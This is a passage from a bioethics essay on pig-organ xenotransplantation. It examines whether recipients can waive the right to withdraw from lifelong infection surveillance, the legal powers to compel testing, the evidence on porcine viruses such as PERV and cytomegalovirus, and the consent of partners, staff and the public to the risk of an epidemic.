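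Denner objects that xenotransplant recipients do not expect a period of impaired judgement. They are starting a treatment with continuing obligations, and a recipient who refuses a test in year six may be thinking clearly. Denner reports that Hurst et al. (2024) also found Ulysses contracts inappropriate for xenotransplantation.

The comparison with psychiatry may even count against a Ulysses contract for pig organs. A psychiatric patient asks her doctors to trust the decision she made when she was thinking clearly, whereas a transplant recipient's judgement, if it is ever impaired, is most likely to be impaired when she signs. She may be dying or worn out by dialysis, and may have no other treatment available. Fovargue (2025), in *Governance, regulation and public trust in xenotransplantation*, notes that some patients waiting for a human kidney recognised that they might feel pressured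 to join a pig-organ trial if there was no alternative. Six years later the recipient knows how the transplant went and what the monitoring is like, so holding her to the contract would often mean trusting a decision made in desperation over a calmer one.

Ulysses was also bound for only a short time, mainly for his own good and his crew's, whereas a recipient would be bound until death. After a failed transplant, most of the benefit of binding her would go to strangers.

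The objection does not rule out every binding promise, though. Societies hold many competent people to commitments they regret. A soldier who enlists for four years usually cannot resign after two, because others rely on him to stay, not because he needs protection from his own irrationality. A supporter of the waiver could likewise drop the comparison with Ulysses and argue that the public allowed a risky transplant only because the recipient promised to be tested. That seems a better argument, but it makes the waiver a promise to the public, so the question is whether a research participant can make such a promise binding.

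### Whether the right is inalienable

A right is inalienable if its holder cannot give it up, even voluntarily. The classic example is from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill reasoned that the usual reason to let people make their own bargains is respect for their liberty. A man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in one act, so respect for liberty is no reason to hold him to the sale.

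Lifelong surveillance is very different from slavery, because a recipient who owes a few blood samples can still choose where to live, whom to marry and what to do with nearly all of her time. Mill's example therefore doesn't show that she can't waive the right to refuse them. But he went on to say that people should perhaps have some freedom to back out of every agreement except those about money. He also thought that someone who has encouraged others to rely on a promise owes them something when he breaks it, which fits the case of a recipient who stops attending fairly well.

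Eric Chwang argues in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2008) that participants may sometimes waive the right. He says we should normally presume that people can give up their rights, because stopping them for their own good is paternalistic. He considers whether research is an exception because a waiver might be exploitative or irreversible and researchers have intimate access to the participant's body, but concludes that these reasons are not enough to make the right inalienable. Terrance McConnell defends the opposite view in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2010).

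One practical argument for making the right to withdraw impossible to waive does not depend on paternalism. If sponsors could ask for waivers, a company worried about losing data would have good reason to put one in its consent form, and patients with no alternative would sign. The right would then protect only people who could bargain. Governments bar tenants and employees from signing away some rights for the same reason, and American research regulations already treat participants this way.

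Schaefer and Wertheimer's reasons for having a right to withdraw apply more strongly to some parts of the follow-up than to others. A blood test is a minor intrusion on the body, whereas weeks of isolation would be a serious one. A recipient can easily imagine giving a blood sample, but she cannot know what tests investigators will want in 30 years. Public trust is a reason to keep the right even for small burdens, since news that police had taken a woman to hospital for a blood test would probably put others off enrolling.

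A narrow waiver is easier to defend than a broad one. A recipient might promise to give one blood sample a year for ten years, with any extension requiring fresh consent. She would know almost exactly what she was agreeing to, and if she later regretted it, the burden would be small. The waivers in the xenotransplantation debate are usually for life and cover whatever surveillance turns out to involve, so a recipient who agreed to one would have very little idea what the right to withdraw might have protected her from.

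Even an inalienable right to withdraw has limits, since the state could still quarantine a recipient who had a dangerous infection. Suppose officials may also compel a person to be tested without her prior agreement when the danger is high enough. A waiver would then matter only if there were some lower level of danger at which officials may compel someone who has promised to be tested but not someone who has not. Chwang's view allows for such a level, but a strict view of inalienability does not, because on that view a promise does not change what others may do to the person who made it.

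### A recipient who stops attending in year six

Suppose a woman receives a pig kidney in an American trial that follows the federal guidance. Her body rejects it in year four, surgeons remove it and she starts dialysis near her home. Nobody has found a pig infection in her. In year six she stops answering the study team's calls.

On the FDA's schedule, the team might take years to notice, because her last sample was at the second anniversary and the next is not due until year seven. A team that sees its participants every 24 weeks would know within months. In either case, the team should first find out what she wants, because her silence doesn't mean she has withdrawn. She may have moved, or she may dislike the journey but accept home visits from a nurse. If she says she is leaving the study completely, the team has to stop testing her.

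Suppose the sponsor then wants to enforce the form she signed. Consent is permission, and a person who withdraws permission does not normally owe the other side anything. If the sponsor called the form a contract, it would first have to overcome the regulations that protect withdrawal, and then it would need a remedy. Courts are very reluctant to order people to perform personal services, and nobody else can give a blood sample in her place. The sponsor could ask for money, but it would have to show what the missing sample had cost it. The people the sample was meant to protect are not parties to the agreement, and as far as anyone knows she has not harmed them.

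A health department can act without a contract, but it needs legal grounds. Bobier and colleagues found no American precedent for compulsory lifelong surveillance of otherwise healthy people. Public health laws tend to name particular diseases, and some state codes let officials act only after they have been told that a contagious disease is present. Federal officials can detain people only for diseases on a list that the president sets by executive order. The list includes smallpox, infectious tuberculosis and influenza strains that could cause a pandemic, so a dangerous pig flu might qualify. The list does not include pig retroviruses. A president can add a disease quickly, as George W. Bush did with SARS in 2003, but only after someone has identified it.

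American law sometimes burdens healthy people to protect others. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on a man who was not ill but had refused smallpox vaccination. However, smallpox was already spreading in his city, and the law required only a single vaccination. The woman in year six would be tested for the rest of her life for an infection that nobody has found in her and that may not exist.

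The law in England and Wales is more flexible than the public health laws Fovargue describes, which tend to require a confirmed illness from a specific disease. The Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, as amended in 2008, also covers a person who "may be" infected. A magistrate can order such a person to have a medical examination or health monitoring, but only if satisfied that the infection could cause significant harm, that she might pass it to others and that the order is necessary to reduce the risk. The order must state its duration, and isolation is limited to 28 days at a time, though a magistrate can extend it.

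In England and Wales, at least, a magistrate can therefore make an order against someone with no detected infection, but having once had a pig kidney would probably not be enough. Anyone might be infected with something, and the magistrate needs evidence about an actual infection. But suppose surgeons had given the pig's other kidney to a man who has now tested positive for a harmful pig virus. That would be a specific reason to think the woman has it too, and a magistrate could reasonably order a test. In the United States, the same evidence might persuade a state court, depending on the state's law. Federal officials can also act on evidence of exposure without a positive test, but only if the disease is on the list.

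In practice, the law could probably compel her to be tested if other evidence pointed to danger, but not to attend the routine visits meant to find that evidence. If every recipient stopped attending, the authorities might not find out about the man's infection in time to act.

Somebody also has to know that she has stopped. The United Kingdom set up a special regulator for xenotransplantation in 1997 and disbanded it in 2006. *Update on the ethical, legal, and technical challenges of translating xenotransplantation* (Thom, Ayres and Cooper, 2023) reports that nothing permanent had replaced it, and that the authority overseeing human transplants had no remit for animal ones. If the woman moved abroad, an order from her old country would be of little use. Experts at a symposium the paper describes called for cross-border agreements covering recipients who move.

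Withholding care may be the hospital's most effective threat, and it is also the hardest to defend. The hospital could refuse to dialyse her until she gave a sample. That would penalise her for withdrawing, which the federal rules forbid, and she would die if she still refused. If she had a human kidney instead of being on dialysis, the hospital could withhold her immunosuppressants, but that would destroy a scarce organ to obtain a blood test. Either threat might also drive her away from the doctors most likely to notice an infection.

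The hospital would use its position much better by making it easier for her to attend. Her dialysis nurse could take the sample during a session, while her blood is already flowing through the machine, and send it to the study laboratory, sparing her another needle and another journey. Someone must pay for this for decades, and *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* recommends that the sponsor and the transplant centre agree on a funded plan before anyone enrols. The plan should state who is responsible for surveillance if the trial closes or the sponsor pulls out. She could still say no, but many people who stop attending are probably put off by the inconvenience rather than the test itself.

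A legislature could go further by passing a law specifically for xenotransplantation. Legal scholars proposed one more than 20 years ago, after concluding that consent law, contract law and the public health statutes of the time could not ensure compliance. Recipients would have a legal duty to attend and would pay a fine if they did not. The scholars accepted that this would violate recipients' fundamental rights but thought American courts would find the violation justified.

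A fine is much milder than having police bring a woman in for a blood test. It would not need a waiver, because the law would impose the duty and the consent form would only have to tell her about it. But a fine would be hardest on poorer recipients, and many people on dialysis cannot work. Governments could put some of the pressure on sponsors instead. Fovargue suggests financial penalties and suspending or terminating trials to encourage compliance, and a company that stood to lose its trial would have a strong reason to send the nurse.

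Any such law would have to state what danger it was meant to prevent. In 2023, Bobier and colleagues thought the risk to the public of infections from pigs was still too vague and too poorly understood for a legislature to act on.

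## How likely an infection is to spread beyond the recipient

For a pig virus to harm people outside a trial, the donor pig has to carry it and screening has to miss it. The virus then has to infect human cells, multiply in a recipient who is taking immunosuppressants, and spread to someone else. Researchers know a good deal about which viruses pigs carry and how some of them behave in laboratory cells. They know less about what happens in recipients, and almost nothing about whether a recipient could pass a pig virus on.

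### Viruses in the donor pig

Breeders can eliminate most pig viruses by selecting animals that test negative, weaning piglets early, keeping them from their mother's first milk, or using antiviral drugs and vaccines, according to *Neutralizing Antibodies Against the Porcine Endogenous Retroviruses (PERVs)*. The pigs then live in closed units with filtered air and sterilised feed and water. Producers call such animals "designated pathogen-free". *Logistics of clinical xenotransplantation* explains that this means free of the pathogens on a list drawn up for the intended use, so a pig can qualify while carrying a virus that isn't on the list. *Xenotransplantation in Nephrology* reports that there is no standard protocol for which pathogens to test for, or how and when to test.

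None of these methods removes porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs). A retrovirus copies its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects. Long ago, retroviruses did this in the egg or sperm cells of pigs, and pigs have inherited the copies ever since. Denner (2022), in *Virus Safety of Xenotransplantation*, puts the usual number at around 60 per pig.

All pigs have two types of PERV that can infect human cells, PERV-A and PERV-B. Most also have a third type, PERV-C, which infects only pig cells. But PERV-C can recombine with PERV-A, and *Reliable Polymerase Chain Reaction Methods for Screening for Porcine Endogenous Retroviruses-C (PERV-C)* warns that the hybrid can infect human cells and multiplies faster than PERV-A.

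The two main producers of pig kidneys deal with PERVs differently. eGenesis inactivates them by gene editing. One of its pigs supplied the kidney for the first living recipient in 2024, and *Gammaretrovirus Infections in Humans in the Past, Present, and Future* reports that this pig had 69 edits, including the inactivation of 59 PERV copies. Tim Andrews's kidney also came from a pig with inactivated PERVs, according to Hindustan Times' *Pig kidney kept man off dialysis for 9 months*. None of the ten edits in the pigs for United Therapeutics' EXPAND trial alters a PERV, and neither does the single edit in its thymokidney.

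A cheaper precaution is to breed only from pigs without PERV-C, which prevents the hybrid virus from forming. *Porcine to Human Heart Transplantation* suggests that this may make editing unnecessary. That view is defensible as long as no recipient becomes infected, but every organ from such a pig still contains viruses that can infect human cells, so the public's protection depends on what happens in the recipient.

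Some pig viruses, including hepatitis E virus genotype 3, already infect people without any transplant. People can catch this genotype from undercooked pork, and pig caretakers and vets are at higher risk. Producers can test for it and exclude infected animals, so the danger is manageable if the tests work.

### The virus that screening missed in David Bennett's donor

The University of Maryland's first pig-heart patient was David Bennett, aged 57. The donor pig came from a line without PERV-C, and the producers tested it every three months, according to *How should cardiac xenotransplantation be initiated in Japan?*. They still missed porcine cytomegalovirus, which, like other herpesviruses, can lie dormant in an animal that looks healthy.

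The screening used nasal swabs and PCR, a technique that copies a chosen piece of DNA until there is enough to detect. Several swabs came back negative. *Compassionate Use of Genetically Engineered Pig Cardiac Xenotransplantation in a Human* (Mohiuddin, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that, after Bennett died, the team tested the pig's stored spleen and found a tiny amount of the virus's DNA, 3.8 copies in 100 nanograms of DNA. They also found antibodies to the virus in the pig's blood. Antibodies remain after a virus becomes dormant, so an antibody test before the operation would probably have ruled the pig out.

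Mohiuddin and colleagues write that the pig had passed testing "with all available techniques", but Denner says better methods already existed, including an antibody test. The danger of a false negative was also known. *Effective Detection of Porcine Cytomegalovirus Using Non-Invasively Taken Samples from Piglets* had described a donor pig that passed the virus to a primate through its transplanted heart, even though the virus was undetectable in the pig. Denner's criticism therefore seems fair, although Mohiuddin and colleagues are right that nobody has established the best sample or PCR test for a dormant infection.

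Tests found the virus's DNA in Bennett's blood on day 20, and the level kept rising. His doctors had reduced his antiviral drugs because his white blood cell count was too low, and they later switched him to a stronger antiviral. The heart worked well for 47 days. Then it swelled and stiffened, and a biopsy on day 50 showed badly damaged capillaries. Bennett died on day 60.

It's hard to say how much of this the virus caused. Mohiuddin and colleagues give two other possible causes: Bennett's own antibodies, which may have attacked the heart, and antibodies pooled from human blood donors, which his doctors had given him to treat an immune deficiency. When the team later tested the donor product, it bound strongly to the pig's cells. The experiments in baboons make the virus a plausible cause. Infected pig hearts lasted no longer than 30 days in baboons, according to *How, where and when to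 screen for porcine cytomegalovirus (PCMV)*, while two animals with uninfected hearts survived 182 and 195 days.

The risk to the public depends more on where the virus was multiplying. A virus has to switch on its genes to reproduce, so Mohiuddin and colleagues looked for the RNA that active viral genes produce. They found it in the pig heart but not in Bennett's liver, spleen or kidney. All of his organs contained viral DNA, but only alongside pig DNA, so cells or virus particles from the heart had probably circulated through his body without infecting it.

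Bennett's case shows that a virus can escape detection in repeated screening, multiply in the transplanted organ and possibly contribute to the patient's death. Nothing in the case suggests that he could have infected anyone else.

### Whether pig viruses can infect human cells

In the laboratory work behind the FDA's 1997 halt, Patience and colleagues found that PERVs could pass from pig cells to human cells grown alongside them. *The potential advantages of transplanting organs from pig to man* reports that PERVs also spread in immune-deficient mice injected with pig cells.

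The evidence on porcine cytomegalovirus is more reassuring. In *Porcine Cytomegalovirus/Porcine Roseolovirus, Previously Transmitted During Xenotransplantation, Does Not Infect Human 293T*, Jhelum, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) mixed equal numbers of virus-producing pig cells and human kidney cells that carried a gene for resistance to the drug hygromycin. After several days they added hygromycin, which killed the pig cells. On day 21 they tested the remaining cells and found human DNA but no pig DNA and no virus. When they repeated the experiment with hygromycin-resistant pig cells as the target, the virus infected roughly 59 per cent of them, which showed that the method could detect an infection.

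Jhelum and colleagues, who include Denner, chose this human cell line, called 293T, because its antiviral defences are weak. They reason that if the virus can't infect these cells, it can't infect normal ones. This doesn't quite follow, because a virus must also get into the cell, usually by attaching to a molecule on the cell's surface. Different types of human cell have different surface molecules, so 293T cells might resist the virus simply because they lack the right one.

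This matters because one study, from 2008, did report an infection in human fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell. Jhelum and colleagues point out that it lacked critical controls and could not rule out that infected pig cells had contaminated the culture. They may well be right, but they did not repeat the experiment on fibroblasts. An older study that found no infection used 293 cells and a line of B cells, a type of white blood cell.

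Herpesviruses sometimes cross between species. Jhelum and colleagues cite a baboon cytomegalovirus that infects human cells in the laboratory and that doctors found in people who had received baboon livers. But evidence beyond tests on one cell line suggests that porcine cytomegalovirus doesn't infect humans. Nearly all slaughterhouse pigs carry it, yet nobody has reported a human infection outside transplantation, even in people with weak immune systems. Together with the results from Bennett's organs, this makes the virus an unlikely source of an epidemic.

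### What tests of recipients have found

PERVs are the harder case because they do infect human cells in the laboratory. In 1999, Paradis and colleagues reported finding no PERV infection in 160 people treated with living pig tissue. Denner's *Porcine Endogenous Retroviruses and Xenotransplantation, 2021* reports no transmission in trials that gave insulin-producing pig cells to people with diabetes, or in primates that had lived with pig organs for a long time. *What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation*, a summary of recent congress papers, also reports no evidence of transmission in early clinical work.

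The laboratory result may not carry over to patients. Denner (2018), in *Why was PERV not transmitted during preclinical and clinical xenotransplantation trials*, proposes that the transplant does not release the virus, or that defences inside human cells and the innate immune system stop it. Transplant drugs mainly suppress T cells and antibody production, so the defences inside each cell may well keep working. But this is only an explanation for the absence of infections, and the outcome could differ in a recipient with more active PERVs or unusually heavy immunosuppression.

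Testing a recipient for PERV infection is tricky because any stray pig cells in the blood also contain PERVs. *Physiology and immunology of a pig-to-human decedent kidney xenotransplant* (Montgomery, Stern and Fathi, 2025) describes a transplant of a pig kidney and thymus into a brain-dead person whose body doctors kept functioning for research. Six blood samples contained PERV DNA, but all six also contained pig mitochondrial DNA, which comes only from pig cells. The team concluded that stray pig cells or cell debris could explain the result.

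That is the most likely explanation, but a few infected human cells among the pig cells would have given the same result. A stricter test measures the ratio of PERV DNA to other pig DNA. If the virus had copied itself into human cells, this ratio would be higher in the patient's blood than in the pig. Mohiuddin and colleagues made this comparison with Bennett's blood cells and found no sign of such copying.

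Montgomery and colleagues also found DNA from PERV-C, the type that breeders are advised to exclude, in the donor pig. They found no PERV-C RNA, which suggests that the copies were inactive. The result is still a good reason to test each donor rather than assume that a herd is free of PERV-C.

Among the living recipients since 2024, Andrews has the clearest published result. His doctors monitored him for pig pathogens and detected no transmission, according to Daily Tribune's *Pig Kidney Bridge to Human Transplant Marks Medical First* (2026). The result is reassuring about the pathogens they tested for, but it is weak evidence about PERVs in United Therapeutics' trials because the PERVs in his kidney had been disabled. In another recent case, *Porcine xenotransplantation in the clinical era* reports no evidence of pig viruses spreading to a brain-dead recipient of a pig liver, but that experiment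 lasted only ten days.

None of this research found an infected recipient, so none of it measures how easily a recipient could infect someone else. That would depend heavily on the virus. A pig influenza could spread through the air within days, but it would usually make the pig or the patient visibly ill, so doctors would have a fair chance of noticing it. A retrovirus would probably spread slowly, through blood or sex, which would give the authorities more time to respond, but only if someone were still testing the recipient.

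### What zero infections in 160 people can show

Paradis and colleagues found no evidence of PERV infection in 160 people exposed to pig tissue, which suggests that infection is uncommon but doesn't prove that it never happens. If each person exposed has the same chance *p* of infection, independently of the others, and the tests find every infection, then the chance that none of the 160 is infected is (1 − *p*)<sup>160</sup>.

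If *p* were 1 per cent, this would happen about 20 per cent of the time, so a clean result would be no surprise. If *p* were 5 per cent, it would happen less than once in 3,000 studies. The usual convention is to find the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>160</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 1.9 per cent.

By the rule of three, if no cases are found among *n* people, the 95 per cent upper bound on the infection rate is about 3/*n*. For the 160 people in this study, that is 1.9 per cent. A higher rate is therefore implausible, but the result is consistent with a rate of 1 per cent, one in a million or zero.

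At a rate of 1.9 per cent, about 190 of 10,000 recipients would be infected. The table shows the same calculation for groups of other sizes, assuming that nobody in each group is infected.

| People tested, with no infections | 95% upper bound on the infection rate | Infections among 10,000 recipients at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (as many as have received eGenesis kidneys) | 45% | about 4,500 |
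| 133 (planned enrolment of EXPAND, EXTEND and RESTORE together) | 2.2% | about 220 |
| 160 (Paradis and colleagues) | 1.9% | about 190 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Even if the three kidney trials enrol everyone planned and nobody is infected, they alone will give a slightly weaker bound than the 1999 study did. Their evidence will still be much more relevant, because many people in the 1999 study had only a short exposure, for instance when doctors passed their blood through a pig organ outside the body. A kidney recipient has living pig cells in contact with human ones for months or years while taking strong immunosuppressants. If infection needs a long exposure or a weakened immune system, most of the 160 people in the 1999 study were at little risk, and its effective sample size is much smaller.

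The calculation also assumes that the tests catch every infection and that infections are independent, which makes the risk look lower than it may be. If the tests caught only half of all infections, the upper bound would double to about 3.7 per cent. Infections may not be independent because pigs from one herd share many of their viruses, and a virus missing from the producer's list could reach dozens of recipients before anyone noticed. Even a long run of healthy recipients of transplants from one herd is weak evidence about which viruses the next herd carries.

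The figure of 1.9 per cent is the highest rate reasonably consistent with one study, not an estimate of the true rate. The later follow-ups and the biology both suggest that the true rate is far lower, and for PERVs it may be zero. But this evidence concerns particular known viruses, so it sets no upper limit on the rate for a virus that nobody has identified.

### A small chance of an epidemic

The congress summary concludes that infection does not currently appear to be a primary barrier to using pig organs in patients. This seems right for the recipient, because someone who might die on dialysis has much more to fear from rejection, or from ordinary infections that immunosuppressants make more likely, than from a pig retrovirus.

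The risk to the public is different because the harm has no obvious upper limit. As an invented example, suppose each transplant had a one-in-a-million chance of starting an epidemic that would kill a million people. Across 10,000 transplants, the chance of an epidemic would be about 1 per cent, but the expected number of deaths would be 10,000, or one member of the public for every recipient. If the chance per transplant were one in a billion, the expected number would be ten, and the transplants would almost certainly be worth it.

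No study of recipients could tell these two possibilities apart, since ruling out a rate of one in a million would require observing about three million people and finding no cases. A low probability therefore does not settle the matter. How low it must be depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, which is also unknown.

One objection is that invented numbers can make any activity look unacceptably risky. Pig farming exposes huge numbers of people to pig viruses every day, and few people would ban it because of a hypothetical epidemic. Anyone who treats transplants differently needs to explain why they are more dangerous than farms.

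A transplant carries living pig cells past the skin and the gut, and doctors then suppress the immune response that would destroy them. Porcine cytomegalovirus, which seems harmless to slaughterhouse workers, may have helped to kill Bennett, but if so, it acted from inside the pig heart. To cause an epidemic, a pig virus would have to adapt to human cells, and there is no evidence that any has done so in a recipient.

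That risk seems too small to justify stopping the trials, but large enough to justify precautions that cost little compared with the transplant, such as excluding pigs with PERV-C, testing for antibodies and storing samples. The case for compelling people to accept surveillance is weaker, because surveillance would burden them much more. The congress summary reports that both the general public and people with kidney disease name infection from pigs as their leading safety concern.

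### Infections from human organs

Denner replies that human organs can also carry viruses. They have infected recipients with human cytomegalovirus, Epstein–Barr virus, hepatitis viruses and even rabies. A surgeon offered a kidney from someone who has just died has little time for tests and limited knowledge of how the donor lived, whereas a producer can raise a pig in a closed unit and test it repeatedly for months. Denner thinks it is increasingly feasible to supply pig organs that are freer of viruses than many human ones.

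This is a strong argument for a patient choosing between a pig organ and a human one. Denner gives no infection rates for either kind of organ, so the comparison is still an expectation rather than a finding. It is a reasonable expectation because most pig viruses, unlike human viruses, are not already adapted to human cells.

Pig organs could infect fewer recipients than human organs do and still carry a greater risk of an epidemic. When a human kidney transmits cytomegalovirus, one patient becomes ill with a virus that is already common, and the rest of the population is hardly any worse off. A pig virus that adapted to humans would be new, and nobody would have immunity to it.

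How much repeated screening helps depends on why a test fails. Suppose a swab misses an infection half the time because the amount of virus in the nose goes up and down. Four swabs on different days would miss it only one time in sixteen. But if the virus is dormant and never reaches the nose, more swabs won't help detect it. Bennett's donor seems to have been closer to the second case.

Adding a different test therefore helps more than repeating the same one. The University of Maryland School of Medicine reports that researchers have since developed more sensitive tests for dormant porcine cytomegalovirus. A producer can also use metagenomics, which sequences all the genetic material in a sample, to look for viruses that aren't on any screening list. This could reveal an unfamiliar virus in a donor pig, but researchers would still have to work out whether it could infect people.

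## Who can accept an infection risk on behalf of others

If a pig virus adapted to humans and began to spread, the transplant recipient's consent would not cover anyone else the virus infected. That could be her husband, a nurse who handled the kidney or a stranger in another country. Researchers can easily talk to the husband before the operation, but he may not feel free to object. Nobody can ask every stranger who might be infected, though strangers would feel free to object.

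### Partners, relatives and carers

The FDA defines a recipient's intimate contacts as people who have repeatedly engaged in activities that could lead to an exchange of body fluids with the recipient. Sexual partners qualify, and so do household members who share a razor or toothbrush. Living in the same home or hugging the recipient isn't enough. The definition suits a virus that spreads as HIV does, but it would be much too narrow for a pig influenza, which could infect people who only shared a meal with the recipient.

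*Close contacts of xenograft recipients* (Hurst, Padilla and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider category that includes carers and everyone in the household. A daughter who changes her father's dressings and drives him to the clinic is a close contact. Besides infection, she might face stigma, a loss of privacy, quarantine, and guilt if she passed on a new disease. She can't easily protect herself by keeping her distance, because her father depends on her.

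Under the federal guidance, the recipient is responsible for warning current and future partners about the infection risk. The sponsor should make counselling available to the recipient's family and contacts, but nobody asks the contacts for permission. Hurst and colleagues compare five ways of dealing with contacts.

| Option | What it involves | Their assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Only the recipient consents | Roughly current practice; contacts lack the information they need |
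| B | The recipient lists close contacts, and the team explains the risks and gives each an assent form that needs no signature | Preferred |
| C | Contacts sign a consent form and give baseline blood samples | Turns contacts into research subjects and may shut out patients whose contacts refuse |
| D | The list extends to contacts of contacts, and the recipient keeps it up to date for life | Has no natural end, since neighbours and schoolmates have contacts too |
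| E | The recipient stays in hospital until the infection risk has fallen | Nobody knows how long that takes, and some infections may stay hidden for years |

The assent form in option B contains the basic elements of a consent form, but it works more like a notice. A husband who reads it can decide to stop sharing a razor or to sleep in another room, but he cannot stop the transplant if he objects to it.

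That seems right, because a veto would let him decide whether his wife stayed on dialysis, a power that spouses do not have over other treatments. His signature would also be weak evidence of consent, because few husbands would feel able to refuse. Requiring it would mostly put pressure on him and give the sponsor a document to cite if he later fell ill.

Maschke and colleagues also oppose making enrolment conditional on monitoring contacts. They argue that researchers cannot compel people who have not enrolled in a trial to accept its procedures. They would invite contacts into the consent discussion, explain what monitoring might involve and give them a list of symptoms to watch for. This is close to option B. However, Hurst and colleagues also think the surveillance planned for recipients might justifiably extend to contacts. An unsigned form gives nobody permission to take a contact's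 blood, so the team would have to ask the contact again, or a health department would need legal grounds to order the test.

An early sample from a contact would be as useful as the recipient's stored ones, since it could show whether an infection found in year eight was new. The FDA's *Public Health Service Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* (2022), a statement supporting the guideline's renewal, discusses a letter in favour of more blood testing of recipients, their families and their social and sexual contacts. The agency agreed that such testing would help to trace a slow-developing infection, but left the guideline unchanged. A trial could still offer contacts an optional baseline test. Those who accepted would have their own right to withdraw, and a refusal would not stop the patient from receiving the kidney.

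Young children in the household are a harder case because the parent who would normally decide for them may be the patient who wants the kidney, and the other parent is hardly neutral. Hurst and colleagues want an independent patient advocate at the sessions where contacts learn about the risk. That advocate, or a second one, could also consider the transplant from the child's point of view.

### A partner who arrives years later

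A list of contacts drawn up before the operation will go out of date. Suppose a man receives a pig kidney at 45, divorces, and meets someone new at 52. If he tells her about the transplant early, she is in one respect better placed to consent than his wife was, because she can leave before she is exposed and without endangering anyone's treatment.

But he may not tell her. He feels well, he doesn't want to lose her, and if surgeons have removed the kidney, he may think there is nothing left to tell. The guidance relies on him to warn her, even though he has the most to lose by doing so. The study team owes him confidentiality and may not know she exists.

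A team that sees him every 24 weeks could ask at each visit whether he has a new partner or someone new at home, and offer to explain the risk to both of them. On the FDA's five-yearly schedule, he could begin and end a relationship between two appointments, and if he has left the study, nobody will ask him about new contacts.

A legislature could make it a crime for a xenotransplant recipient not to tell his partner about the infection risk. Some American states punish people who know they have HIV and do not tell their sexual partners. But those people have a diagnosis, while the recipient would be hiding only the possibility of an infection that no doctor has found. A criminal penalty would probably also make recipients less willing to discuss their relationships with the study team. The duty to tell a partner is better left as a moral one, and an honest warning would include how little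 evidence of danger there is.

If a xenotransplant recipient's partner learns of the infection risk only after a year, she can leave him but cannot undo the exposure. A sponsor could at least promise free testing, and any treatment they needed, to partners who came forward at any time. This would also give the recipient something useful to offer when he told her.

### Staff who touch the organ

At Northwestern University, staff who come into direct contact with the pig kidney in the EXPAND trial must consent to join a surveillance programme for pig pathogens. Other staff may choose to join. The university's biosafety committee noted the rule at its meeting on 17 December 2025 and recommended printing it on the biohazard sign.

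Many conditions of work require consent in this way. A nurse "must consent" only if she takes part in the operation, and she may refuse and stay out of it. How voluntary her consent is depends on what happens to her if she refuses. If she can swap with a colleague and keep her pay and standing, her consent is about as free as anyone's agreement to a job. If her manager will mark her down as unreliable or dismiss her, she has much less choice. A nurse who finds the operation on her rota is also in a different position from a surgeon who has chosen to build a career on transplanting pig organs.

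The FDA estimates that about 25 health workers are involved at each transplant centre, so a hospital can probably manage without one who declines the infection risk. It should settle who will take part before the day of surgery, preferably through someone other than the surgeon running the trial.

American workplace rules treat hepatitis B vaccination more leniently. Employers must offer the vaccine to staff who are exposed to blood at work, but a worker may decline it by signing a statement. The vaccine mainly protects the worker, whereas surveillance for pig viruses also protects her patients and family, which justifies a stricter rule about who may enter the operating theatre. That rule doesn't let the hospital compel her to continue with surveillance afterwards. If she stops giving samples a year later, the hospital can bar her from future pig kidney transplants, but it cannot undo her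 earlier exposure. Her position is then much like that of a recipient who stops attending follow-up, though her exposure was far smaller.

Other staff, such as paramedics, dialysis nurses near the patient's home, or a surgeon who removes the patient's appendix ten years later, will treat the recipient without having agreed to the infection risk. Hurst and colleagues leave the protection of hospital staff to occupational health departments, and the US Public Health Service guideline describes an occupational health programme for people who care for recipients. A small dialysis clinic is unlikely to have a programme for pig viruses, so its staff depend on the ordinary precautions against infected blood, which work whether or not anyone has warned them. For a nurse, safe needle disposal may matter more than the wording of a consent form. In photographs from Northwestern, some containers for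 used needles appeared to be overflowing, and the biosafety committee recommended that staff not overfill them.

### Everyone's consent or nobody's

Once an infection risk extends beyond the household and the hospital, getting everyone's consent soon becomes impossible. If an activity that might harm others required the agreement of everyone at risk, any one of them could veto it. In a city of a million residents, if each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be about 37 per cent. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would be practically zero. Such a rule would forbid driving, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them.

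The patient's consent alone is not enough, because the patient, the surgeon and the company all have their own reasons to go ahead and little reason to weigh the interests of the strangers who would suffer most in an epidemic.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick held that people have rights against being harmed without their consent, and asked whether imposing a small chance of harm also violates those rights. If any chance of harm did, almost every action would be forbidden. A threshold would avoid this, but he doubted that a theory of natural rights could set one in a principled way. He therefore considered allowing people to impose risks on others if they compensated either those actually harmed or everyone exposed.

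Compensating only the victims works for minor damage, such as a dented car. It would fail after an epidemic, because the company responsible would be bankrupt and the dead could not be compensated. Nozick also pointed out that people fear some harms even when they know they will be compensated, and this fear harms people who never become victims.

Paying everyone exposed would avoid the first problem. In the previous section's invented case, 10,000 transplants carry a 1 per cent chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. In a world of eight billion, each person's chance of dying is about one in 800,000. If the fair price of such a risk is its probability multiplied by an arbitrary $10 million, each person should receive $12.50. The total is $100 billion, or $10 million per transplant, which would end the programme. If the chance of an epidemic were a thousand times smaller, the total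 would be $10,000 per transplant, which a health system could probably afford. Each person's share would then be slightly more than one cent, too little to send individually, but a sponsor could pay the money into a public fund for outbreak detection and treatment.

Nozick also thought that people protected by a ban could owe compensation to those it restricts. If a society forbids a man with epilepsy to drive because he might crash, the people made safer should compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. Nozick limited this principle to activities that are common and important in people's lives, so a pig transplant may not qualify. But seeking treatment for kidney failure is surely important, and a public that bans one treatment to protect itself has a stronger duty to improve the other treatments.

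Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can override. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) he proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can pass this test because a pedestrian accepts some danger from other people's cars and in return may drive, take a bus or call an ambulance.

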